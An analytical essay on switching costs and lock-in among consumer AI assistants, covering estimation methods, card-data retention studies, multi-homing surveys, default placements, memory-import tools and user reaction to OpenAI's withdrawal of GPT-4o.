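Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, notes that laboratory experiments gave only weak support to the assumption about undercutting. Shy's theory also requires customers of both sellers to have the same switching cost, but its calculations produce different ones. In the Finnish data, the estimated cost of moving from one bank to the smallest was $464, while moving back cost less than $5, and moving to the largest bank had a negative cost. Salies revised the theory to allow for these results by treating the switching cost as a net figure that includes the value customers attach to the other product. This makes the model more consistent,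 but most people don't use "switching cost" to mean a net figure.

Carlsson and Löfgren's airline study has the same difficulty. They applied the formula to domestic flights in Sweden between 1992 and 2002 and got a switching cost for the national carrier, SAS, of almost 70% of the average ticket price. A large part of this reflected perceived quality, such as having more departures, and they could not separate habit from the rest. The frequent-flyer scheme accounted for about 12% of the ticket price. This estimate is more convincing than the total because a court restricted the scheme in 2001, so they could compare the periods before and after.

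The formula is most useful for comparisons over time. Takalo (2020), in *Switching Costs in the Finnish Retail Deposit Market*, repeated Shy's calculation about 20 years later and found costs from €200 to nearly €1,400 per customer. These costs had risen by roughly 50% in real terms but had not changed relative to the average balance. As one would expect, the highest figure was for a bank whose customers can't take their loyalty bonuses elsewhere.

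Other methods make fuller use of company data. *Estimating switching costs* models how banks set their rates when each borrower has some chance of staying or leaving, and estimates a switching cost of 4.1% on bank loans, about a third of the average interest rate. The method needs no records of individual customers, but it depends on banks behaving as the model assumes.

### Asking customers

A diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving one product who go to a particular rival. If 100 people stop using ChatGPT and 50 of them move to Gemini, the diversion ratio from ChatGPT to Gemini is 50%. Competition authorities use these ratios to judge which products compete most closely. The ratios don't measure how hard it is to leave a product, because the ratio in this example would be 50% whether ChatGPT started with 500 users or 500,000.

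Surveys can ask users directly for their second choice. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants what they would use for each kind of task if their main assistant were unavailable. Substitution was concentrated in certain tasks. Researchers could observe actual substitution during an outage, but someone who uses Gemini for an afternoon while ChatGPT is down does not have to give up anything they have stored in ChatGPT.

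Using several products is weak evidence of low switching costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, found that they commonly use two or three, and takes this as a sign of low switching costs. The finding shows that opening a second account is easy, but not that giving up the first one is. Zou's distinction between trying and relying is more helpful. Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude came from ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of how easily ChatGPT users leave, because the group is so small and ChatGPT was by far the most popular starting point.

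In a choice experiment, researchers vary the features and prices of imaginary products and see which ones people pick. Zou asked each participant six times to choose one of two subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in how the provider handled users' data. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price gives the feature's value in money, just as 1.39 divided by 0.1 gave $14. Participants would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations.

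The plans in Zou's experiment didn't include anything about switching providers. A similar experiment could offer people the same assistant with their history carried over or with an empty history. The price difference they accepted would measure how much they value the data alone. This would separate the value of the data from the effects of learning and habit, which is rarely possible with records of actual choices.

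People may answer survey questions differently when they are not spending their own money. Their answers can also look habitual for reasons unrelated to the market. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) reanalysed a survey in which Swiss travellers chose repeatedly among car, train and a new line called Swissmetro. Travellers who picked the car in one question were more likely to pick it in the next, which the paper attributes to inertia across the questions, not to habits formed in real travel.

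### Counting who stays

Companies and investors most often quote retention rates. A retention rate is a stay rate, so it has the same problems as the stay rates in the taste and memory markets. It also depends on the time period. A monthly rate of 98% is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 78%, but with β at 0.1 the logit formula gives a switching cost of $39 from the monthly rate and $13 from the yearly one. An analyst therefore has to decide how often customers reconsider their choice, and someone with an automatic monthly payment may do so once a year or never.

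A low switching rate doesn't necessarily mean that switching is costly. The UK's Office of Fair Trading explained in a 2003 report, quoted by IPdigIT (2012), that when customers can leave easily, sellers may adjust their prices so that nobody has a reason to.

Retention figures are much more informative alongside a price change. *Estimating Consumer Lock-In Effects from Firm-Level Data* compares how new and existing customers respond to the same change, and finds strong lock-in among personal borrowers in Hungary. If a price rise for an AI assistant cut new sign-ups by 30% but increased cancellations only slightly, the gap would suggest that existing customers were locked in. Part of the gap might still come from taste, because existing subscribers include the people who liked the product most.

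Seat counts are even less direct evidence of switching costs. The law firm's 15% conversion rate for Copilot shows how many people it wanted to equip but doesn't measure the cost of leaving. Renewals are more useful if the analyst knows when each contract ended.

### Costing the move itself

An engineering estimate lists the work needed to change supplier and prices it. For a company that uses a model through an API, this might include rewriting instructions, testing the new model's answers, and changing the software around it. The estimate identifies specific obstacles and can be made before anyone has switched. However, it can easily overstate the switching cost, because the company would have to repeat much of the testing to upgrade to its current supplier's next model. Only the work beyond what an upgrade would require belongs in the switching cost.

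*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) shows that the measured switching cost depends heavily on which price is used as the baseline. Providers keep a processed copy of recent text, called a cache, and charge less to read it again. The researchers sent the same conversation history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not. The new provider charged 1,225% more for a history of 10,000 tokens and 2,529% more for 200,000 tokens. Compared with DeepSeek's price for uncached text, however, the new provider was 44% to 47% cheaper, so the premium came entirely from the value of the existing cache. The premium is also a percentage of a small amount. If re-reading the history costs one cent, a premium of 2,529% is about 25 cents, and the customer pays it once.

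In their marketing, software vendors and consultants sometimes express the cost of migration as a multiple, such as three times the annual licence fee. Such a figure is not worth relying on unless it comes with the projects behind it, the tasks counted and the hours spent. Suppliers that want to keep their customers benefit from a high number, as do consultants who sell help with the move, while rivals trying to win those customers benefit from a low one. The licence fee is also a poor base for the calculation, because halving it would halve the estimate without changing the work of moving away.

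AI providers hold most of the useful data, and each sees only its own customers. A competition authority that can demand records from several providers is therefore much better placed than an academic to estimate the choice model.

| Method | What it identifies | What it misses | Data it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice histories | The effect of the last choice, in money, apart from lasting taste | Why the last choice matters; changes in customers' needs | Monthly choices of the same people across several assistants, with prices that vary |
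| New against existing customers | The effect of already having a supplier or a default | Differences in taste between the two groups | Sign-ups, cancellations and renewals before and after a price change |
| Experiments with defaults and paid trials | Effort, inattention and mistaken beliefs, separately | Costs that build up over years; decisions by organisations | Volunteers who let researchers record which assistants they use for several months |
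| Shy's formula | The switching cost that would explain prices if sellers feared being undercut | Actual switching, quality, serving costs and free products | Prices paid after discounts, and shares that don't count the same customer twice |
| Diversion ratios | Which rivals gain the customers who leave | How hard it is to leave | Where people go after cancelling or during an outage |
| Surveys and choice experiments | The value of single features, including ones not yet on sale | Whether people would act as they answer | A representative sample choosing between plans with and without their history |
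| Retention and seat counts | How many customers stay and how many buy an add-on | Why they stay | Figures by sign-up date, with contract end dates and actual use |
| Engineering estimates | The work and fees involved in moving | Habit, and whether the gain is worth the work | Logged hours from completed and abandoned migrations, less the work of an ordinary upgrade |

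## Do people who pay for an AI assistant stay with it?

Most American consumers who start paying for an AI assistant stop within a year, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses payment-company records from January 2021 to April 2026. Such records can include one person's card payments to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which none of the three providers has in its own data. Egan, Russel and colleagues take the finding as one sign that switching costs are low. The finding is solid, but many of those who stopped seem to have given up paying for AI altogether, and their stopping is weak evidence of how hard it is to change provider.

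### What the card records cover

The data come from the payment company Fiserv and cover 114 billion transactions by 174 million consumers. Each record has a date, an amount and anonymous identifiers for the card and the consumer. Egan and colleagues also know the consumers' ages, incomes and regions. They found the AI subscriptions through the transaction descriptor, the short text that identifies the seller, and focused on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok.

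The study excludes free users and subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. Someone who pays for Claude with a card outside Fiserv's records would look like a non-payer. To reduce this problem, the main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. This left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The data may still miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores (Faisal 2026, *Harvard Study*). Two of the researchers sit unpaid on Fiserv's advisory council, and one of them, Vincent Yao, is also a paid consultant to Fiserv. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

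In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of four providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). OpenAI's 2.4% and Anthropic's 0.5% already add up to that total, so some people must have been paying for more than one. Nearly all payers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Consumers earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

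Other estimates are similar. Bisaha (2026), in *A handful of American households pay for AI*, puts the share of households that pay at 3%, and CBS News reports about 2% from the card data of PNC, an American bank. The highest estimate, 4.5% of consumers, comes from PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026), but it dates from October. PNC found that the share of paying households had grown by about 155% in a year, according to Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*. At that pace, 2.9% in April would have become about 4.6% by October.

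### How long they keep paying

Faisal and a Chinese report on the study, IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), give the share of first-time subscribers who were still paying later.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

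Google kept the smallest share of its subscribers, about 25% after a year according to IT之家, although the range in the paper's abstract goes down to 20%. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70%. Google's low retention is surprising because so many people use its other products every day. But these figures would hardly reflect any effect of Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Anyone with a full year of records had first paid by April 2025, and Google only began rolling out the feature at the start of 2026, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*.

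Lisa also quotes a median retention of 91% for business software. That figure is a share of revenue, not of customers, and it comes from companies that sell to other companies, so it is a poor benchmark for a $20 subscription that one person can easily cancel.

OpenAI lost 23% of its new subscribers in the first month. It then lost about 8% of those remaining each month until the third month, 5% a month until the sixth, and 3% a month after that. If the first month's rate had continued, only 4% would have been left after a year. The rate may have fallen because people who only wanted to try the paid plan left early, so those who remained liked it more. It may also have fallen because each month of use makes leaving harder. A retention curve cannot separate the first explanation, taste, from the second, state dependence.

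PNC's data could easily describe the same behaviour as OpenAI's retention curve, although CBS News reported them under a heading about there being little churn. CBS said subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. Subscribers who follow OpenAI's curve make, on average, a little over seven monthly payments in their first year. Retention figures that give no period are even harder to interpret. An earlier ranking in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* put retention for Google's Gemini Advanced at 60%, which could be good or bad depending on whether it was measured after a month or a year.

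PNC's economists thought seven months suggested that users continued to find value, but some may have forgotten to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied cancellations at ten subscription services in months when customers' cards were replaced, for example because they had expired. A subscription normally renews by itself, but a new card forces the customer to decide whether to continue. Cancellations were much higher in those months. Einav and colleagues estimate that the tendency to let subscriptions run roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given group of initial subscribers.

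If AI subscribers are similar, fewer than 45% of OpenAI's customers would actively choose to continue after a year. That would make the low retention more striking, because forgetting to cancel should raise it. The Fiserv records identify individual cards, so researchers could in principle run the same test on AI subscriptions.

### A model of tastes and second subscriptions

Egan and colleagues also built a model of which services people buy. Its demand side follows a model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007 to test whether a newspaper's website takes readers away from its print edition. Gentzkow found that the two were substitutes once he accounted for some people wanting more news than others. Without that adjustment, they looked like complements, products that are worth more together, because people who read the website were also more likely to read the paper.

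Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude presents the same puzzle. She may want a lot of AI, or she may find that each makes the other more useful, perhaps because she has Claude check ChatGPT's code. In simplified form, with two assistants, the model is:

value of one assistant = its quality + her taste for AI in general + her taste for that provider − its price

value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + second-subscription effect

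Suppose a designer values ChatGPT at $60 a month, Claude at $57 and the two together at $63, before subtracting what she pays. The second-subscription effect is 63 − 60 − 57, or −$54, because ChatGPT already does most of what Claude would do for her. If each costs $20 a month, ChatGPT alone leaves her $40 better off, Claude alone $37 and both together $23, so she buys only ChatGPT. If the effect were zero, both together would leave her $77 better off, so she would buy both.

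Her example also explains the paper's prediction about prices. She values ChatGPT at $60, but OpenAI cannot charge her more than $23 without losing her to Claude. The difference between $60 and the price she pays is her consumer surplus, which stays large because a close substitute is available.

Egan and colleagues estimate the terms separately by following the same people over time, which records from a single month would not allow. A person who pays for some assistant month after month, whichever it is, has a strong taste for AI in general. If she keeps paying the same provider while others switch among several, she has a taste for that provider. The second-subscription effect is estimated from timing. Suppose she pays for ChatGPT in six months of a year and for Claude in six. If the two decisions were unrelated, she would pay for both in the same month about three times. If she never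 pays for both in the same month, she is using one in place of the other. If she pays for both in the same six months, the two are probably complements.

The timing of subscriptions can make the services look more complementary than they are. A programmer may subscribe to ChatGPT and Claude for one busy project and then cancel both, and someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may pay for both until she remembers to cancel the first. Correcting for these cases would strengthen the paper's conclusion that people increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

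By these estimates, people differ greatly in how much they want AI but much less in which provider they want. IT之家 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's taste for OpenAI and their taste for Anthropic. If the two tastes vary equally across people, 89% of the variation is common to both providers and 11% is particular to one.

None of the three terms raises the appeal of the product a person chose last month, as γ does in the standard choice model. Without such a term, habit would mostly look like a lasting taste for one provider. Egan and colleagues found that those tastes were small, which is some evidence that habit is also weak among people who pay.

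Customers were also very sensitive to price. A 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%, an elasticity of about −4.6. If a provider with 100 subscribers raised its price from $20 to $22 a month and lost 46 of them, its monthly revenue would fall from $2,000 to $1,188. This is presumably the response when one provider raises its price alone, so many of the 46 could go to a rival. If all four providers raised their prices together, demand would fall less.

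In the textbook model, a company that maximises its current profit sets its mark-up, as a share of the price, at one divided by the price elasticity of demand. Here that gives about 22%, or a little over $4 on a $20 subscription. A provider that expects to profit from its customers later would accept a smaller mark-up now.

The estimate of price sensitivity is probably the least secure part of the model. Researchers need prices that vary to estimate how people respond to them, and CBS News reports that the vast majority of paying households spent $20 a month. Price changes since the data ended should offer a better test. Google cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June, and OpenAI was considering significant reductions, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). These moves fit the strong pressure on prices in the model, and the response to Google's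 cut would show whether customers are as sensitive to price as the estimate implies.

Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little power over prices and that consumers will keep a large share of the surplus, unless one provider's quality rises to a level that rivals cannot match. So far the best models have converged in quality.

### Changing provider or giving up

Retention falls by the same amount whether a customer leaves ChatGPT for Claude or stops paying for AI, so the retention rate doesn't distinguish the two. The adoption figures do put an upper limit on how many customers had switched. Since 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four providers and 2.4% paid for OpenAI, only about 0.5% paid for another provider but not OpenAI. That 0.5% includes everyone who had dropped paid ChatGPT for a paid rival, as well as everyone who paid for Claude, Gemini or Grok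 and never for ChatGPT.

The retention figures allow a rough estimate of how many people had stopped paying OpenAI. If its sign-ups grew by 8% a month, close to the yearly growth PNC measured, and subscribers left at the rates in the table, then for every 100 people paying OpenAI in April 2026, at least 50 others had paid and stopped. Those former subscribers make up at least 1.2% of consumers, more than twice the 0.5% who could have moved to a paid rival, so more than half of them were probably not paying any of the other three. The calculation ignores people who cancelled and later came back and misses anyone who moved to a rival through an app store, but neither omission seems likely to reverse the result.

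Many customers who cancel a paid ChatGPT plan may still be using the free one, with their account and past conversations intact. They could be locked in to ChatGPT and still count as lost customers in the card data. Others will have received a licence from their employer, which also ends their card payments and has no equivalent at Netflix. Low retention mainly shows that many people decide the paid plan is not worth $20 more than what they can get without it.

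A market in which half the customers stop paying within a year always has many people free to choose again, and theory predicts that sellers will compete for them by keeping prices low. But this effect exists because customers don't feel a strong need to keep paying, and it could disappear if free plans became much worse.

Model releases give more direct evidence about switching. IT之家 reports that in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who moved to it from another provider or renewed rose by about 25%, and by 23% the month after. Those who switched evidently found that the gain outweighed the switching cost. However, the figure combines switchers with renewals. The rise is also proportional, so if four in a hundred users would normally have moved or renewed, five would do so in the month of a release.

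Anthropic's share of consumers tripled to 0.5% between January and April 2026 after it released Claude 4.6, according to Faisal. Most people who paid for ChatGPT evidently kept paying for it, perhaps because leaving was too much trouble or because they thought ChatGPT was just as good. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, which uses worldwide app-store data to follow seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, finds that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading assistants took customers from one another.

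### Why fewer people pay for two

Paying for several assistants is common but has become less so, and Egan and colleagues see this as a sign that the services are becoming interchangeable. If Claude and ChatGPT can do the same things, a second subscription adds little. The decline could also reflect rising switching costs, as people become more attached to one service. Someone whose projects and history are all in ChatGPT may stop paying for Claude because it is a nuisance to start from scratch there each time.

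If the services are interchangeable, people who pay for only one should switch more readily than they used to when a rival releases an improvement. If people have become attached to their provider, they should switch less readily. The weak preferences for particular providers favour the first explanation, but the evidence would be more convincing if the response to releases had also grown from year to year. A rise of 25% averaged over many releases cannot show whether it did.

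The people who pay have also changed. Those who paid in 2023 were enthusiasts, while many who joined later probably wanted one assistant for ordinary tasks and never considered buying two. The model allows for differences in people's taste for AI, which should correct for part of this change. Free plans have also improved, so someone who once paid for both ChatGPT and Gemini can now pay for ChatGPT and use Gemini for free. Card data would show that person as no longer multi-homing, even though they still use both. Zou's survey, which included free use, found that about 43% of users divided their tasks between assistants.

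Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer whom Lisa interviewed, compares advanced users to a mechanic with several screwdrivers. The heaviest users may well use several assistants, and they spend far more than others. According to The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026), which uses card data from the firm Consumer Edge, Claude has far fewer paying users than ChatGPT, but each spends much more, and the gap is widening. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) finds that Claude's mobile app earned over 40 times as much per user as Gemini's in December 2025. The second comparison is less informative because it probably reflects how few of Gemini's many users pay anything.

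Higher spending per payer is hard to explain if assistants are nearly interchangeable, although it can occur even when nearly everyone is on a basic plan. If 19 people pay $20 a month and one pays $200, the average is $29 and that one person accounts for about a third of the revenue. Estimates based on the typical subscriber may not apply to her. She may have built her work around one product, or she may know better than most subscribers which model is best and switch when that changes.

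Far more people use AI assistants without paying. Illingworth cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot and 24% used one daily, so payers are a small minority even of regular users. Payers have thought about the product enough to spend money on it, and the monthly charge prompts them to reconsider. Free users get no such prompt and cannot save money by leaving, so they may use the same assistant for years without comparing it with another, whatever paying customers do.

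## How much do habit, memory and defaults hold users?

Someone who uses a free assistant every day and never compares it with another may be staying for any of four reasons. She may open it out of habit. She may not want to lose what it has stored about her. She may prefer its model's conversational style. Or it may be the assistant that opens when she presses a button on her phone or in her browser or messaging app, in which case she may never have chosen it. The standard choice model combines most of these reasons into one number, the bonus for the product she used last time. Asking what change would remove each reason and leave the others in place helps to tell them apart.

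| What holds the user | A change that would remove only this |
|---|---|
| Habit | An interruption that makes her decide again, as a replaced payment card does for a subscription |
| Stored memory | A tool that copies her history and preferences to a rival |
| Attachment to a model's manner | The provider replaces the model and leaves her account alone |
| Default position | Her phone or browser opens a different assistant, or asks which one she wants |

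Something close to each of these changes has already happened, although not always with AI assistants.

### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited 1,999 American users from the online panel Prolific in June 2026. The users named their main assistant for each of six kinds of task, such as coding, looking up information and companionship. Zou counted 43% as relying on several assistants because they named different ones for at least two kinds of task. About twice as many had tried a second assistant.

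The survey also shows how often people who use an assistant make it their main one. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users who make it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

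Most people in this sample had used Gemini recently, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain much of ChatGPT's lead. Habit, stored history or a better product could still explain it. Zou asked people why they used their main assistant, and Claude's users gave habit the least weight, at 3.3 on a five-point scale. That is still above the midpoint, so users of every assistant seem to think habit matters somewhat.

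Zou asked where people would turn if their main assistant were unavailable. The answers could have provided diversion ratios for each task, but the paper does not report what share chose each alternative. As a rough substitute, we can assume that people who leave ChatGPT divide among the other assistants in proportion to those assistants' existing shares. Across all tasks, 61% would then go to Gemini and 17% to Claude. In coding, where ChatGPT is the main assistant for 39% of users, Claude for 33% and Gemini for 15%, about 54% would go to Claude and 25% to Gemini. The assumption is crude because it ignores what people who leave ChatGPT have already stored in other assistants, but it shows that a single figure for "ChatGPT's closest rival" would be misleading.

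Some of the 43% who rely on several assistants may not have chosen to. That figure would include someone whose employer supplies Copilot and who uses ChatGPT at home, and only 28% of Copilot's paid users pay for it themselves.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, published in March 2026, 170 active users reported using 2.83 assistants on average over six months, and only 17.6% used just one. The sample came mostly from Reddit groups about AI, machine learning and productivity. Four in five respondents used an assistant daily, and more than a quarter were developers, so one would expect them to try many assistants. But adding up the shares of Zou's respondents who had used each of eight assistants in the past month gives almost the same average, 2.9 per person. Those respondents named only about 1.6 different main assistants across their tasks.

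A survey of the whole population suggests that both samples overstate the variety. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), published in June, reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults in which 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore used ChatGPT, and the average user had used about 2.4 of the seven chatbots on Pew's list.

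Pew's figures also imply that about 12% of chatbot users had ever used Claude and about half had used Gemini. In Zou's sample, four months later, 34% had used Claude and 77% had used Gemini within a single month. Both assistants were growing, but people who take paid online surveys are probably also more interested in new tools than most people are. Zou weighted the answers to match AI users' age and education, which would not correct for that greater interest.

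Usage records appear to show less overlap between providers than surveys do. Moore and Moore (2025), in *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. If that figure refers to visits in the same week, it is compatible with the surveys, because someone who uses ChatGPT every week and opens Gemini once a month would count as a Gemini user in Zou's survey but as a ChatGPT-only user in three weeks out of four.

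### Do launches draw users from rivals?

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues conclude in *Three Winning AI Strategies* that launching a new model benefits the company that launches it without measurably harming rivals. If users' ties were weak, a strong new model should draw them away from rival apps. The paper's earlier version, *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, compares the 30 days before and after each of 15 launches. Total daily users of the assistants rose by 13.7% on average. ChatGPT gained users after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

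For Claude's launches, this is a very weak test. Claude's daily users doubled after 3.5 Sonnet, but even in December 2025 it had only about 2.5 million daily users on mobile, compared with ChatGPT's 390 million. If all of them had come from ChatGPT and never gone back, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1% of its users, and ordinary growth would have hidden the loss.

That growth also complicates the average. ChatGPT's daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million over the study while its market share fell from 89% to 79%, which implies the whole market grew by a little over 4% a month. The 13.7% is well above that, but growth came in bursts, and launches close together can each get credit for the same burst. The researchers give this as one reason for claiming only a correlation.

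App totals also can't show how an individual's use changes. A person who starts using Gemini every day and opens ChatGPT half as often as before still counts as one daily user of each. Similar behavior may explain two figures in *State of AI 2026* (2026) from Sensor Tower, the firm that supplied the data for the app-store study. ChatGPT's share of unique users across apps and the web fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, and its mobile app reached a billion monthly users two months later.

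### What being the default does

Google puts Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, and Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp, where competition authorities have looked at rivals' access. These placements bring in users. About 87% of Gemini's mobile users are on Android. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64, while Copilot's and Meta AI's shares are nearly the same in both groups. This is what one would expect if people come across Copilot and Meta AI without looking for them.

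Users don't yet rely much on Gemini or Meta AI. On an average day in December 2025, 17% of Gemini's monthly app users opened it, compared with 43.5% of ChatGPT's, although the Gemini figure excludes people who use it inside Google's search engine or browser. Very few Meta AI users make it their main assistant. ChatGPT became the leader without a comparable default position on phones or computers, so a default is not essential in this market. Defaults may matter more once most people have an assistant and stop looking for others.

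The best evidence on the effect of defaults still comes from the web-search experiment, which Allcott and colleagues first published in January 2025. Asking Google users to choose a search engine moved almost none of them to Bing. When the researchers offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept it, or about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Of the users offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, 81% accepted. Nobody asked them to choose again, and Bing's share among them fell only gradually, to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

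Many people did not care much which search engine they used. Paying them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. Paying $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 to only 74%, so about a quarter of Google's users would not switch even for $25. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it.

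The experiment isolates the effect of defaults better than it separates habit from quality. When the researchers asked people why they had kept Bing after the two-week trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, and people could give both answers. Two weeks is long enough both to form a new habit and to learn that Bing's search results are decent.

In simulations based on the results, removing effort, inattention and mistaken beliefs together raises Bing's share from 11% to 24%. A menu that asks people to choose a search engine when they install Chrome adds only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser adds 39 points but costs consumers $73 a year each, because many then use a search engine they like less. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose some time later, Google's share would fall by 15 points with almost no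 loss to consumers.

People may underrate assistants they haven't tried, as they do search engines. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT the gap was 24 points. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and Zou notes that a survey taken at one time can't show which.

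In *Beyond Benchmarks*, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. The paper attributes the gap to anchoring, in which the first product sets the standard for later ones. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so not rated it, and people who started elsewhere may have done so because ChatGPT didn't suit them. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people their first assistant could settle whether anchoring explains the gap.

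### What an experiment on assistants would need

No experiment of this kind on assistants seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such an experiment could copy the plain choice, the paid trial and the changed default, but it would need at least one more group. Among people paid to try Claude, for example, half would start with a copy of their ChatGPT memory and half with nothing. The difference in how many stay would measure what stored memory is worth to them.

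This kind of trial would be harder to run with assistants than with search. Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers, because parts of their experiment could not run on phones. People often use assistants in phone apps, so volunteers would have to share records of their app use. The trial would also have to measure the share of tasks each person gives to each assistant, since many people use several. It would have to last months rather than two weeks, so that an assistant could build up a memory of someone's work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would release new models during that time, so the trial would need a control group.

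The payments would also need to cover a wider range. Heavy users have the most to lose by switching and would probably turn down $10, so an experiment with small payments would mostly measure people who care little which assistant they use.

### Carrying a memory to a rival

Küsters and Kullas wrote that people cannot transfer their stored conversations and preferences to another provider. That is now only partly true, because Google began offering two ways to bring them into Gemini on 26 March 2026. Sanglaji (2026), the Google product manager who announced them in *Make the switch*, concedes that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel "daunting".

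Users can bring stored information from another assistant into Gemini in two ways. The simpler way is to paste a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored about the user, and then paste that summary into Gemini. Users can also move whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, they can download their archive from ChatGPT or Claude, upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB, and then search and continue their old conversations in Gemini. Anthropic offers the first method for Claude, and its *Switch to Claude without starting over* says it takes under a minute. Android Authority pointed out that with Google's version, the services don't connect to each other, so users have to do the copying themselves.

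The summary of a user's memory is only as complete as the old assistant makes it. Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the assistant not to group or omit anything and to say whether any entries remain, presumably because assistants do leave things out. Claude may lose more when it imports the summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

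One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a small qualitative study of people who use several models, used Gemini for his hobbies because teaching another model about himself would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," he explained. Other participants readily moved the same essay from ChatGPT to Claude for polishing. Memory seems to tie people to an assistant mainly for tasks that depend on that memory.

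Whole conversations transfer better, but a different model continues them and may handle them differently. The user also has to reconnect her calendar, mail and other services. Google's tools make it easier to switch to Gemini but not to leave it. Once she has given Gemini access to her Gmail, photos and search history, its answers draw on material that a rival cannot get from a pasted summary.

Google at first withheld the tools from work and school accounts, users under 18, and everyone in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It later brought them to Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. If stored memory was keeping many people on ChatGPT, Americans should have begun moving to Gemini faster than Britons did between the two launches. Someone with records of individual users could check this easily, although differences in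 Gemini's other features between the two countries would make the result harder to interpret.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Users kept the same accounts, conversations and app, so those who objected were objecting to the loss of the model itself. This makes it the clearest case so far of attachment to a model separate from those other ties. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

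Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Users who depended on it for work faced a more ordinary switching cost, because they had learned the model's quirks and built their routines around them, and GPT-5 made that effort worthless. Many users also complained about having no say in the change. Some of that anger was about how OpenAI handled the withdrawal, and more notice might have reduced it.

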